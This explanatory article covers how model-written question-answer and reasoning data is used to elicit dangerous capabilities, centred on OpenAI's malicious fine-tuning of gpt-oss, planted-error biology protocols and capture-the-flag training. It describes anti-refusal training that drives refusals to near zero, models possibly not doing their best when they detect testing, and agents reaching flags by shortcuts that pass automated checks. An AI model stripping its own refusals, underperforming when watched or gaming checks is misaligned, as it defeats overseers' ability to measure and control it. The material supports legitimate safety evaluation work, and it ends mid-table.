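# Model-generated question-answer and reasoning data in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

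## How documents are turned into training questions, answers and reasoning

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or do other severe harm. AI developers and outside institutes run them. Many are proxy benchmarks, which test harmless or dual-use knowledge, such as how to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, in place of a dangerous skill that nobody wants to test directly. Evaluators ultimately want to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it, and a benchmark score is indirect evidence of that.

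The score also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to bring out the most a model can do on a task, by prompting, tools or further training. Evaluators call this work elicitation. Further training needs data, and in some evaluations another AI model, the teacher, writes part of it by turning documents into questions, answers and worked reasoning. A student model trains on this data and then takes the test. If the teacher writes nonsense, or writes only in the style of the test, the estimate of what a malicious user could do with the student will be too high or too low.

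### Why evaluators retrain a model before judging it

Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. Developers used to report how often such a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that these refusal rates apply only to the released version, while a determined attacker would retrain the model first. As they prepared the release of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, they retrained it themselves to imitate what a capable attacker would do with it, a method called malicious fine-tuning.

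The training has two parts. The first is anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which the student produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on a general science test held up. The second part is training in the dangerous field itself, which uses the question-answer and reasoning data.

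In the same study, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The unmodified model is therefore a poor one to study, since its score doesn't measure what it knows.

### Scarce experts and refusing models

Training a model in a specialist field requires specialist questions, which experts write slowly. For one new biology test, Wallace and colleagues had PhD-level scientists write up laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. The scientists submitted more than 100, of which 52 remained after quality checks. Each had three questions, for a total of 156, which is enough for a test but very few for a training set. The same researchers list the small size of their training data among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. In hazardous subjects, few people have the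 knowledge to write questions, and a large, well-organised collection of that knowledge would be dangerous to keep.

Models can write questions much faster than experts can, but ordinary models refuse many requests about dangerous topics. In April 2026, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with earlier models on a test of practical knowledge about high-concern pathogens. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The test measured refusals to answer questions, not refusals to write training data, but a model that refuses a question would probably also refuse to write its answer key.

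SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then did a safer, related one instead. A teacher model that did this would produce the fewest items on the most hazardous subjects, and some of its items would look complete but answer a different question from the one the evaluator asked.

For hazardous material, evaluators use a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests rather than refuse them, or another unsafeguarded model, meaning one whose refusals and filters are absent or removed. For harmless material, an ordinary teacher model may well be enough. For the gpt-oss study, for example, OpenAI's o3 model inserted errors into published laboratory protocols.

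SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes a recent example of access to an unsafeguarded model. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of its new flagship model, all with the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model's parameters) but different safeguards. Some had the full protections of the public product. One ran without the system-level classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous biological requests before or after the model handles them. Another, which was never released, was "railfree". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from earlier that year, defines the word as a synonym for helpful-only, meaning that the outside filters are off and the model shows no learned refusals. SecureBio got access on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public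 release.

On one benchmark of high-risk requests, the variants with full protections refused everything and the railfree variant refused nothing. The first variant with only the classifiers off refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a replacement that refused 100%. Yet the pre-release variants all scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology knowledge when SecureBio excluded refused questions. A model's knowledge and its willingness to answer can vary separately, and a model used to teach hazardous material needs both.

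SecureBio tested the railfree variant directly and did not use it to write training data. Its access also lasted less than three weeks, whereas a developer can keep such a model for as long as it likes. (Whether an attacker could get hold of a comparable teacher is a separate matter.)

Removing safeguards does not fully elicit a model's capabilities either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested versions without the public product's cyber guardrails and still described its results as the models' minimum capabilities. A model may also not do its best when it can tell that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as reporting more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

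### From a page about bread to a training set

The process is much the same for any subject, and developers of ordinary training data have described it in detail. For example, a passage in a guide to baking bread might give a basic dough recipe of 500 g of flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 5 g of dried yeast. It might also state that the dough doubles in about 90 minutes at 24 °C and in about three hours at 18 °C, and that salt slows the yeast.

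The first step is to select usable passages, such as the bread passage, and discard others, such as a page of links to other recipes. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned about a million general web documents into 1.2 million question-answer pairs. It used a model to remove pages that were mostly menus and headers, as well as fragments with too little context to verify an answer. The pipeline in *Legal-R1* (2026), which works on legal texts, applies a narrower test, checking whether a text has enough information for a particular type of task. The bread passage would support a question about rising times but not one about the history of sourdough. Selection can remove a lot of text. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) used a model to extract existing exercises from 12,800 university textbooks and found usable ones in over 60% of the mathematics chunks, but in only about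 a tenth or less of the chunks in other subjects.

Next the teacher writes questions that the passage can answer. Each question must make sense on its own, because the student will not see the passage in training or in a closed-book test. So instead of "How long does it take to rise?", the teacher has to write something like "How long does a wheat dough with 1% dried yeast take to double at 24 °C?" To get more variety out of each document, Cen and colleagues told the teacher to write from the viewpoint of up to three different readers. For bread, these could be a professional baker, a food chemist and someone whose loaf has just failed. The questions must also not give away the answer, which is easy to do by accident. For example, "At 70% hydration, how much water per 100 g of flour?" gives away its answer because 70% hydration means 70 g of water per 100 g of flour.

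Cen and colleagues asked only for short answers (a number, a name or a brief phrase, such as "about 90 minutes") because a program or a second model can easily compare these with a student's attempt. Fan and colleagues also wanted explanations, so they had a model rewrite each answer using its source passage. If the training requires it, the teacher adds a reasoning trace, which is the written steps a model produces before its final answer. A trace might read, "350 divided by 500 is 0.7, so the dough has 70% hydration, so 800 g of flour needs 560 g of water."

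A checker, usually another model, then compares each item with the passage and rejects items whose answers are wrong or leaked. The *Legal-R1* pipeline also rejects items with broken formatting, no answer, or a question that does not fit the source.

Duplicates must also be removed, because a fact that appears forty times will crowd out the others. The simplest method looks for identical text, but it misses questions that mean the same thing in different words, such as "How long does dough take to double at 24 °C?" and "At 24 °C, when will a dough have doubled?" For this reason, the pipeline in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) follows exact matching with an optional comparison by meaning.

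The last step keeps test questions out of the training set. If the student has already trained on a question from the test, its score partly measures memory of that question. Rewording defeats simple matching here as well. Fan and colleagues therefore looked up the five most similar test questions for every training question and had a model judge whether any of them was a paraphrase. They published the number of items left after each stage:

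| Stage | All subjects | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted pairs | 945,683 | 104,320 | 560,162 |
| After removing duplicates | 767,893 | 71,693 | 472,740 |
| After filtering out defective items | 728,767 | 70,102 | 444,126 |
| After removing test questions | 651,840 | 52,850 | 424,714 |

The last step removed items that overlapped with tests, which were about 4% of the remaining mathematics items and about 25% of the remaining biology items. If an evaluator trains a model on biology questions without this step and then gives it a public biology test, much of the score could reflect overlap.

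### Four products

The bread guide can yield four different kinds of training material, and they teach different things.

The simplest training examples are factual question-answer pairs, such as "How much salt goes with 500 g of flour?" with the answer "Ten grams." They suit both supervised fine-tuning, in which the student model learns to reproduce given answers, and reinforcement learning, because short answers are easy to grade. When a teacher model writes the pairs, usually from source documents, they are called synthetic question-answer data.

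To make an error-finding task, the teacher adds an error to a correct text. For example, it copies the recipe but changes 10 g of salt to 100 g, and the student has to find the mistake. The evaluator already knows the answer because the teacher made the change. However, the task only works if the change really spoils something. Dough made with 355 g of water instead of 350 g is still fine, so a student that correctly finds no fault with it would get no marks.

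Worked reasoning, like the hydration calculation, shows a method that also applies to quantities not in the guide. It is harder to check than a fact because it can contain a wrong step and still reach the right number.

Records of tool use log the steps a model takes to complete a task. For example, a model working on a bread recipe might search for the protein content of a particular flour, read the result, run a calculation and adjust the water. A student model trained on these records learns when to use a tool and what to do with the output, but it may learn very little about bread.

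### How many errors get through

Suppose a teacher works through 1,000 documents about baking and writes ten questions for each, which makes 10,000 items. If 5% have wrong answers, 500 are false and 9,500 are true. Suppose further that the checker catches half the false items and wrongly rejects a tenth of the true ones. It leaves 250 false items and 8,550 true ones, so the error share falls from 5% to 250 in 8,800, or about 2.8%. In general, for an initial error share $e$, a checker that catches a share $c$ of the false items and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the true ones leaves an error share of

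$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

The evaluator loses 950 good items to remove 250 bad ones. The lost good items are probably not a random selection. A checker weaker than the teacher seems likely to get the hardest questions wrong, and those may be the most important ones for a test of expert knowledge.

The remaining errors have different effects depending on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the student model learns to repeat the false statement. In reinforcement learning with a false answer key, the model is rewarded for wrong answers instead of correct ones.

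A second checker lowers the error share only if it catches some of the errors that the first one missed. If it is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, 125 false items and 7,695 true ones remain, an error share of 1.6%. If it misses every error that the first one missed and also rejects another tenth of the true items, all 250 false items remain among 7,695 true ones, and the error share rises to 3.1%.

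The second case is fairly realistic. Suppose the teacher writes the question "What happens if a baker puts the salt directly on the yeast?" and answers that the yeast dies and the dough will not rise. Cooking websites often repeat this claim, which is much exaggerated. The passage says only that salt slows yeast, so a checker that sticks strictly to the passage would reject the item as unsupported. A checker that relies on general knowledge learned from the same websites would pass it. Reasoning traces are especially prone to this problem because many of their steps go beyond anything in the source.

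Several studies have measured how much models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. This is relevant to the common practice of having one model check questions written by a related model. Cen and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4.1 write the questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini check them.

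The 2025 finding suggests that using a checker from a different company would help somewhat. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that among models judging which of two answers is better, errors were about as correlated between providers as within the same provider. The tasks differ, so the two results need not conflict, but an evaluator should not count on switching providers to help. Switching to a different type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader, a "decision model", and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, even when set to think harder.

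The remaining option is to have human experts check the items, but the shortage of experts was the reason for using a teacher model. The ERI pipeline has a model rate a random 10% of its items. A person rating the same share of the 8,800 bread questions, at five minutes each, would need about 73 hours. By comparison, SecureBio's three experts spent a total of about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. An expert could still read a sample of a few hundred items and estimate the share with errors without relying on the models' agreement with each other.

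### Three ways a score can rise

Suppose the student now takes a closed-book test on bread and does better than before. The training may have supplied knowledge: the student did not know how temperature affects rising time, and now it does. It may have taught the test's format, for example how to choose among five options or how long an answer should be. Or it may have removed refusals, so that the student now writes down what it knew all along. (Nobody refuses to talk about bread, but the third possibility matters a great deal in biology.)

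Comparing OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-6 Astra shows, almost in isolation, how refusals affect test scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI added no training data and did no new fine-tuning. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%.

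The score therefore depends on how refusals are counted. A model that refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 70 right scores 49% if refusals count as wrong, 70% if they are left out, and 79% if they count as right. SecureBio leaves them out in its refusal-corrected scores, while OpenAI counts them all as right to estimate the capability that safety training might be hiding. Leaving refusals out can mislead, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it answers. When the refusal rate reaches 90%, very few answers remain to average.

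The effects of training format on test scores are easier to overlook. Fan and colleagues observed that models trained on multiple-choice science questions got inflated scores on multiple-choice tests and struggled with calculations. Cen and colleagues found that some of their comparison models, after further training on plain documents, failed to start answering at all. They therefore gave every comparison model 10,000 question-answer examples with short reasoning, so that all had practised the format. The model trained by reinforcement learning on the synthetic questions still averaged higher, at 52.1 against 48.7 for the best of the others, so format alone probably does not explain the gain. It is less clear whether knowledge does, because the largest jump was on a mathematics test, from 47.6 to 58.0, which looks more like the result of practice in reasoning than of facts learned from web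 pages.

The three sources of improvement matter to different degrees when estimating danger. Learning the test format doesn't help an attacker, who isn't taking a test. Removing refusals does help, but an attacker can do that without specialist data. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology model to anti-refusal training and web browsing. The synthetic questions are supposed to add new knowledge, which helps an attacker only if it is true. A higher score doesn't guarantee that, since even false documents raised scores in the Deep Ignorance experiments. An evaluator can partly separate the three sources by removing the refusals first, then training one copy of the student on the subject and another on questions in the same format about something unrelated, such as cheese. The difference between the two copies' scores is the part of the improvement most likely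 to come from new knowledge.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer did this, or how good its data was. Wallace and colleagues state that they share only "high-level details" of their procedure, and they did not release the retrained models. They describe the planted-error data in two sentences, without giving the number of items or an error rate. Fan and colleagues, whose subject is textbook science, published their prompts, their data and the item count at every stage. Withholding such details about a hazardous data set is easy to justify, since a full account would help the people it is meant to guard against. But it leaves readers of the gpt-oss study with no figure to replace the 5% assumed for the bread questions.

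## OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss: planted errors in laboratory protocols

OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, in two sizes. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology, and trained another copy on hacking challenges. Part of the biology data came from o3, a stronger OpenAI model. The researchers had o3 put mistakes into laboratory protocols, and gpt-oss learned to find them.

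OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level but was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Why debugging got its own training data

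METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. By then o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, which involves finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures. If a retrained gpt-oss beat the experts on ProtocolQA too, the test results would give little reason to rate it below High. METR therefore gave this test particular attention, and one of its six most urgent recommendations was to train gpt-oss on biology data similar to ProtocolQA. METR lists the o3 data set as OpenAI's response to this recommendation.

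Wallace and colleagues give their own reason, which is that debugging was the skill furthest from the level of human experts in their initial experiments. Both accounts can be true. METR could only recommend work that OpenAI could finish within 14 business days, so OpenAI probably made the data quickly. (METR wrote its review under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the text. It reports one material edit and no change to its conclusions.)

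### An answer key without an expert

As with the 100 g of salt in the bread recipe, the teacher's own note of the planted error is the answer key. For example, a custard recipe might tell the cook to heat 500 ml of milk until it steams, pour it slowly onto four egg yolks whisked with 80 g of sugar, and stir the mixture over low heat until it reaches about 80 °C. If the teacher changes 80 °C to 100 °C, which would scramble the yolks, the student earns its reward by naming that change.

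The method is useful because planting an error is much easier than finding one. A model can plant an error if it understands one step of a protocol well enough to ruin it, but to find an error in an unfamiliar protocol it has to consider every step and know what each one does. The o3 model scored below experts on both of OpenAI's debugging tests, so its answers would have been unreliable if the researchers had given it faulty protocols and asked what was wrong with them. It could still write questions with known answers because it had planted the errors itself. In principle, a student model could even become better at debugging than its teacher, since the answer key doesn't depend on how well the teacher can debug.

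The planted errors went into a reinforcement learning run along with public and internal sets of biology questions, web-browsing tasks and the anti-refusal data. During the run, gpt-oss alternated between reasoning and searching the web. Wallace and colleagues don't give the share of each kind of data.

### What can go wrong with a planted error

The original protocol may already contain an error. Suppose a custard recipe from the internet includes the step of pouring boiling milk onto the yolks all at once, which can curdle them. The teacher overlooks this and plants an error by changing 80 g of sugar to 800 g. A student that objects to the boiling milk is right, but its answer doesn't match the key and gets no reward. Training on many such items would discourage some correct knowledge about custard. Wallace and colleagues took their protocols from the internet and don't describe checking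 them for existing errors.

The planted change may also be harmless, like the extra 5 g of water in the bread dough, and a student then gets credit under the key for objecting to it. A teacher below expert level will probably plant harmless changes fairly often, because it has to judge which details matter.

A made-up example shows how these two problems add up. Suppose one recipe in ten is already faulty and, independently, 15% of the planted changes are harmless. Out of 1,000 altered recipes, 765 contain only the planted fault. Another 85 contain both an old fault and a planted one, but the key lists only the planted one. In 135 recipes nothing is wrong, and in the last 15 the only real fault is missing from the key. Nearly a quarter of the items could then penalise a correct answer. An evaluator could reduce this problem by mixing in some unaltered recipes, so that the student also practises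 answering that a recipe is fine.

A model's errors may also differ from the ones people make. A teacher model edits text, so it tends to change numbers, swap ingredients or reorder steps. But a cook who ruins a custard has usually read the recipe correctly. Perhaps the pan was thin and one side overheated, or the cook stirred only the middle and let the edges burn. Proofreading the recipe would reveal neither mistake, because the instruction to stir is correct. A student model trained on edited recipes might become very good at spotting implausible numbers but learn little about stirring.

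If the original protocol is online, a model with a search tool can look it up, compare the two versions and report the difference without knowing any biology. Wallace and colleagues blocked certain websites to prevent this kind of cheating when they tested models on ProtocolQA. They don't mention a similar block for the training on planted errors, although those protocols came from the internet. Even without a search tool, a model might remember a common protocol from its original training.

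### Two tests of debugging

ProtocolQA is fairly similar to the planted-error data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test's 108 questions introduce "egregious errors" into common published protocols, describe the failed result and ask how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted the questions from multiple choice to short answer, which makes guessing harder. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test for comparison. METR notes that an earlier version overestimated models' performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

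Because the ProtocolQA protocols are public, a good score could partly reflect memory. After outside reviewers asked for more checks, OpenAI added a second debugging test, TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in the gpt-oss study. It uses the 52 unpublished protocols that scientists had written up from their own work. If a protocol came from a publication, its author had to change at least several steps significantly. Each protocol has three questions, and each question includes a step that someone might plausibly perform badly and describes the result. The errors often concern physical technique, such as how to break up a tissue sample, and the model being tested has to infer the cause from the bad result. In the custard example, the question would describe a smooth custard with brown flecks, and the answer would be that the cook didn't scrape the edges of the pan.

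Another 12 scientists with PhDs provided the human baseline. They and the models answered the same subset of 52 questions, one for each protocol. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which was 36.4%. So even specialists got most of the questions wrong, perhaps because each knew only some of the techniques.

This is a small test. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends mainly on the third- or fourth-best person. With 52 questions, a model that truly answers 36.4% of such questions correctly would usually score somewhere between 23% and 50%, because the standard error is

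$$\sqrt{\frac{0.364 \times 0.636}{52}} \approx 0.067$$

and a 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. Using all 156 questions would narrow the interval, though by less than the number suggests, since three questions about the same protocol are not independent. A gap of a few points on this test would mean little.

### Results

The retrained model answered biology questions well but debugged protocols poorly. The table combines the model card's comparison with experts and Wallace and colleagues' comparison with o3. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals did not lower its scores.

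| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

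The sources differ on two details. In the model card, o3 has the highest score on the practical-knowledge test, while Wallace and colleagues put their retrained model one point ahead. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, whereas the model card covers the released one, and a one-point difference is too small to matter. OpenAI also calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a "consensus" baseline, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. The second label seems more likely, because a consensus score counts the experts' most common answer, which is easy to identify in multiple choice but much harder in free text. The label doesn't affect the result, because every model also scored below the median expert.

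Wallace and colleagues say the models fall "far short" of experts at tasks such as debugging, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The targeted data did not bring gpt-oss to expert level on either test.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable, but often only slightly. It did slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, and was within the noise of all three on the long-form questions. Its clearest lead, on TroubleshootingBench, was statistically significant. However, gpt-oss already had a significant lead there before the biology training, so the planted errors cannot be the main reason for it.

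The comparison is uneven because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other models. On the long-form questions, they used prompts designed to get around the other models' refusals, but they acknowledge underestimating what those models could do in the worst case. OpenAI claims that gpt-oss added little to what open-weight models could already do. If retraining would also have improved the others, the real advantage of gpt-oss was even smaller than it looked, and the overall danger from open-weight models was larger.

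SecureBio ran four further tests with OpenAI. One covers essential knowledge for working with particular human pathogens, and another has 200 questions on basic methods in molecular biology. A third uses 101 virology troubleshooting questions that can be answered without images, since gpt-oss handles only text. The last has 70 open questions that require knowledge held by very few specialists. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and probed the models by hand. According to OpenAI, it found the retrained model below o3 in overall reliability and depth in this work.

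Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the weak debugging counted in OpenAI's decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and OpenAI replied that it makes the judgement through "a holistic process". It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them.

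The gpt-oss experiment remains useful mainly for its method, because all of these scores describe models from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a current one. OpenAI has since released much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It has also continued to study laboratory work, publishing *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* in November 2026.

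### What produced the improvement

Wallace and colleagues explain that the hacking version improved so little because most of the biology improvement came from anti-refusal training and browsing, and the hacking version gained little from either. Their explanation probably fits the overall biology improvement better than it fits debugging. The released model refused often on only one of OpenAI's four tests, the long-form questions about threats, where the retrained model beat the experts. OpenAI checked that the model never refused the protocol questions, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove there. Browsing may have helped by turning up general advice about a technique, but OpenAI blocked websites that might contain ProtocolQA answers, and the TroubleshootingBench protocols were not online. Any improvement in debugging must have come from some mixture of browsing, planted errors,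 the other biology data and more practice at reasoning.

Researchers usually separate such causes with an ablation, which means repeating the training with one ingredient left out. The August 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues includes no run that leaves out only the planted errors. It reports scores for the original gpt-oss, a version with only anti-refusal training and the fully retrained model, and it compares results with and without browsing. But the full retraining added the browsing practice, the planted errors and all the other biology data together.

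OpenAI reports in its model card that it tested data resembling ProtocolQA during training "to confirm no harmful uplift" and added the findings to the paper. The only such finding in the paper is that gpt-oss still fell short of experts "even with the additional targeted data". That result is for the whole data mixture, so the planted errors could have helped somewhat, done nothing, or made the model worse.

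If the planted errors had raised the ProtocolQA score by eight points, more or better data might have closed the rest of the gap, in which case OpenAI's estimate of what an attacker could achieve would be too low. If the errors had added nothing, gpt-oss might have reached its limit, which would be reassuring. But the dataset might equally have been too small, as the researchers acknowledge, or have contained too many wrong answers or the wrong kinds of error, and an attacker with access to real experts could do better.

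The researchers did test two other explanations for the model's limits. One was that it lacked knowledge, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of its original training data and roughly halved several other biology data sets. The researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and the two models scored about the same. The halving therefore probably did little harm, although the models also differ in other ways. The researchers still think that restoring the filtered documents might improve the model further.

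The other explanation is that the model knew the answers but gave them inconsistently. In that case, asking it many times and taking the most common answer should raise the score. This didn't raise the score on the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, which suggests that the model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Neither check addresses the quality of the planted errors.

The experiment is good evidence that this particular training did not make gpt-oss an expert at debugging. OpenAI used its strongest reinforcement learning methods, and the retrained model still scored below o3, which scored below the experts. The experiment is much weaker evidence that no available data could have done so, and it provides almost no evidence about whether planting errors works to teach debugging.

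A full ablation would have required another training run. Holding back some of o3's altered protocols and testing gpt-oss on them would have taken less compute, but Wallace and colleagues do not report such a score. If gpt-oss had become good at finding o3's errors but not those in TroubleshootingBench, the likely problem would be that model-made errors differ from human ones. If it had remained poor at both, the cause would more likely be faulty answer keys, too little training or the limits of gpt-oss itself.

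## Training on a stronger model's solutions to hacking challenges

OpenAI retrained a copy of gpt-oss for cybersecurity using capture-the-flag challenges. In these practice security puzzles, players look for a hidden string of text, called the flag, and submit it to prove they solved the puzzle. In a very easy one, the player might receive a message with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, and shift the letters back to reveal the flag. Harder challenges involve analysing a program without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a running website. School pupils, students and professionals compete in them, and players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved each one.

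### What a flag proves

An evaluator can check a generated solution by running it and comparing the flag it returns with the correct one, which takes almost no time and no expert. This also avoids relying on a second language model as the checker, which might make the same mistakes as the teacher model. The equivalent check for a generated biology answer would be a laboratory experiment, which is far too slow for thousands of training items.

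However, a correct flag doesn't show how the model found it. Suppose the teacher finds the flag in a notes file that someone forgot to delete, instead of breaking the letter cipher. The run passes the check, and a student trained on it learns to look for notes. To find out how common such shortcuts are, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, ran six recent models on 240 challenges and reconstructed what each model did. Depending on the benchmark, the logs contained a real exploit for only 62% to 87% of the flags. Some of the rest were still legitimate. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered 9 from its training data. Still, Milner and colleagues point out that developers who select training runs by flag don't check how the model found it.

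### OpenAI's trial with gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues sorted public challenges into high-school, collegiate, professional and uncategorised sets. They kept the professional set for the final test and used the other 264 challenges for reinforcement learning. The retrained model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints in five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps.

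They then tried supervised fine-tuning. They had an internal precursor of o3 attempt the high-school and uncategorised challenges, and kept only its successful runs. They trained gpt-oss on these runs, either unchanged or after gpt-oss had reworded each message in its own style. Neither approach improved gpt-oss's score.

The researchers also had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best, which helped only slightly, and they estimated the effect of retrying a challenge many times. They report that none of these additional methods gained more than four percentage points. That figure presumably leaves out very large numbers of retries, because they also fitted the curve

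$$\text{share solved after } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software could afford that, but on a live system so many attempts would probably attract attention.

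Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model's poor agent skills, the general skills needed to carry out a long task with tools. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, dropped promising approaches and guessed at answers. It had already been trained extensively in these skills, so the researchers were not surprised that extra training on hacking added little.

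This diagnosis explains the reinforcement learning result better than the supervised one. The stronger model's successful runs presumably showed the reasonable time management and tool use that gpt-oss lacked. Either there were too few of these runs (Wallace and colleagues don't say how many they used) or gpt-oss couldn't learn those habits by imitation.

The researchers also admit that they had plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't yet know about. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI describes its test results as likely lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

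### Why a good solution can be hard to imitate

If the teacher writes very differently from the student, much of the supervised fine-tuning trains the student to copy the teacher's phrasing. Rewording the teacher's solutions is meant to prevent this.

Tool use adds a second mismatch, between the teacher's actions and the student's. For example, a teacher that never mistypes a file name never shows how to recover from that error. If the student mistypes one when working alone after training, it is in a situation that its training data didn't cover. Rewording the teacher's solutions can't fix this, because it presumably leaves the sequence of actions unchanged.

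More recent work deals with the actions directly. *PIVOT* (2026) notes that a successful teacher run can be hard to learn from when it is far from anything the student would do. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the student starts the task and the teacher takes over partway through. The student then trains only on the teacher's steps, which show how to continue from the student's own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers another method, in which the original student replaces words in the teacher's text that it would have been unlikely to write, and the teacher then continues from the altered text.

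A more capable teacher model may produce a weaker student. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected 8,100 successful runs from each of four teachers on the same everyday computing tasks, then trained identical student models on each teacher's runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% on the final test and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, but the larger student trained on Claude's runs scored 15.5%, while the one trained on DeepSeek's scored 20.6%.

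Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from how often each teacher inspects files and folders before acting. DeepSeek inspected the relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, and Claude before 2.5%. When the researchers stopped the student from learning DeepSeek's inspection steps, the student's score fell to 13.8%. Part of that drop could come from having fewer steps to learn, but in a smaller comparison, leaving out relevant inspections hurt performance more than leaving out the same number of random steps.

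The larger student also learned from failed runs. After training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, it scored 16.1%, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful Claude runs. OpenAI's filter removed all failed runs, so it may have discarded some useful examples. The precursor of o3 may also have worked too efficiently for gpt-oss to learn much from its runs, though nobody has tested this.

### Cyber-Zero's reconstructed runs

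In the same month as OpenAI's study, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that generated solutions worked well. The researchers had no access to the original challenges, many of which disappear after a competition, so they had the model DeepSeek-V3-0324 reconstruct how each challenge might have been solved, using 6,188 public write-ups of 4,610 challenges.

The model played both the contestant, which was given only the challenge, and the computer, which was also given the write-up and the flag. As the computer, it generated plausible output for each command and gave a hint when the contestant got stuck. Zhuo and colleagues kept runs that ended with the correct flag and that a model judged to agree with the write-up. They used 9,464 of these runs for training.

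The researchers checked for the flag but did not verify the solutions by running them. The flag came from a model that already knew it, and a command that would fail on a real computer could succeed on the simulated one. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) notes that simulations of this kind take few resources to produce but can contain a lot of invented detail.

The final tests, however, used real challenges. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters:

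| Benchmark | Level | Challenges | Before | After |
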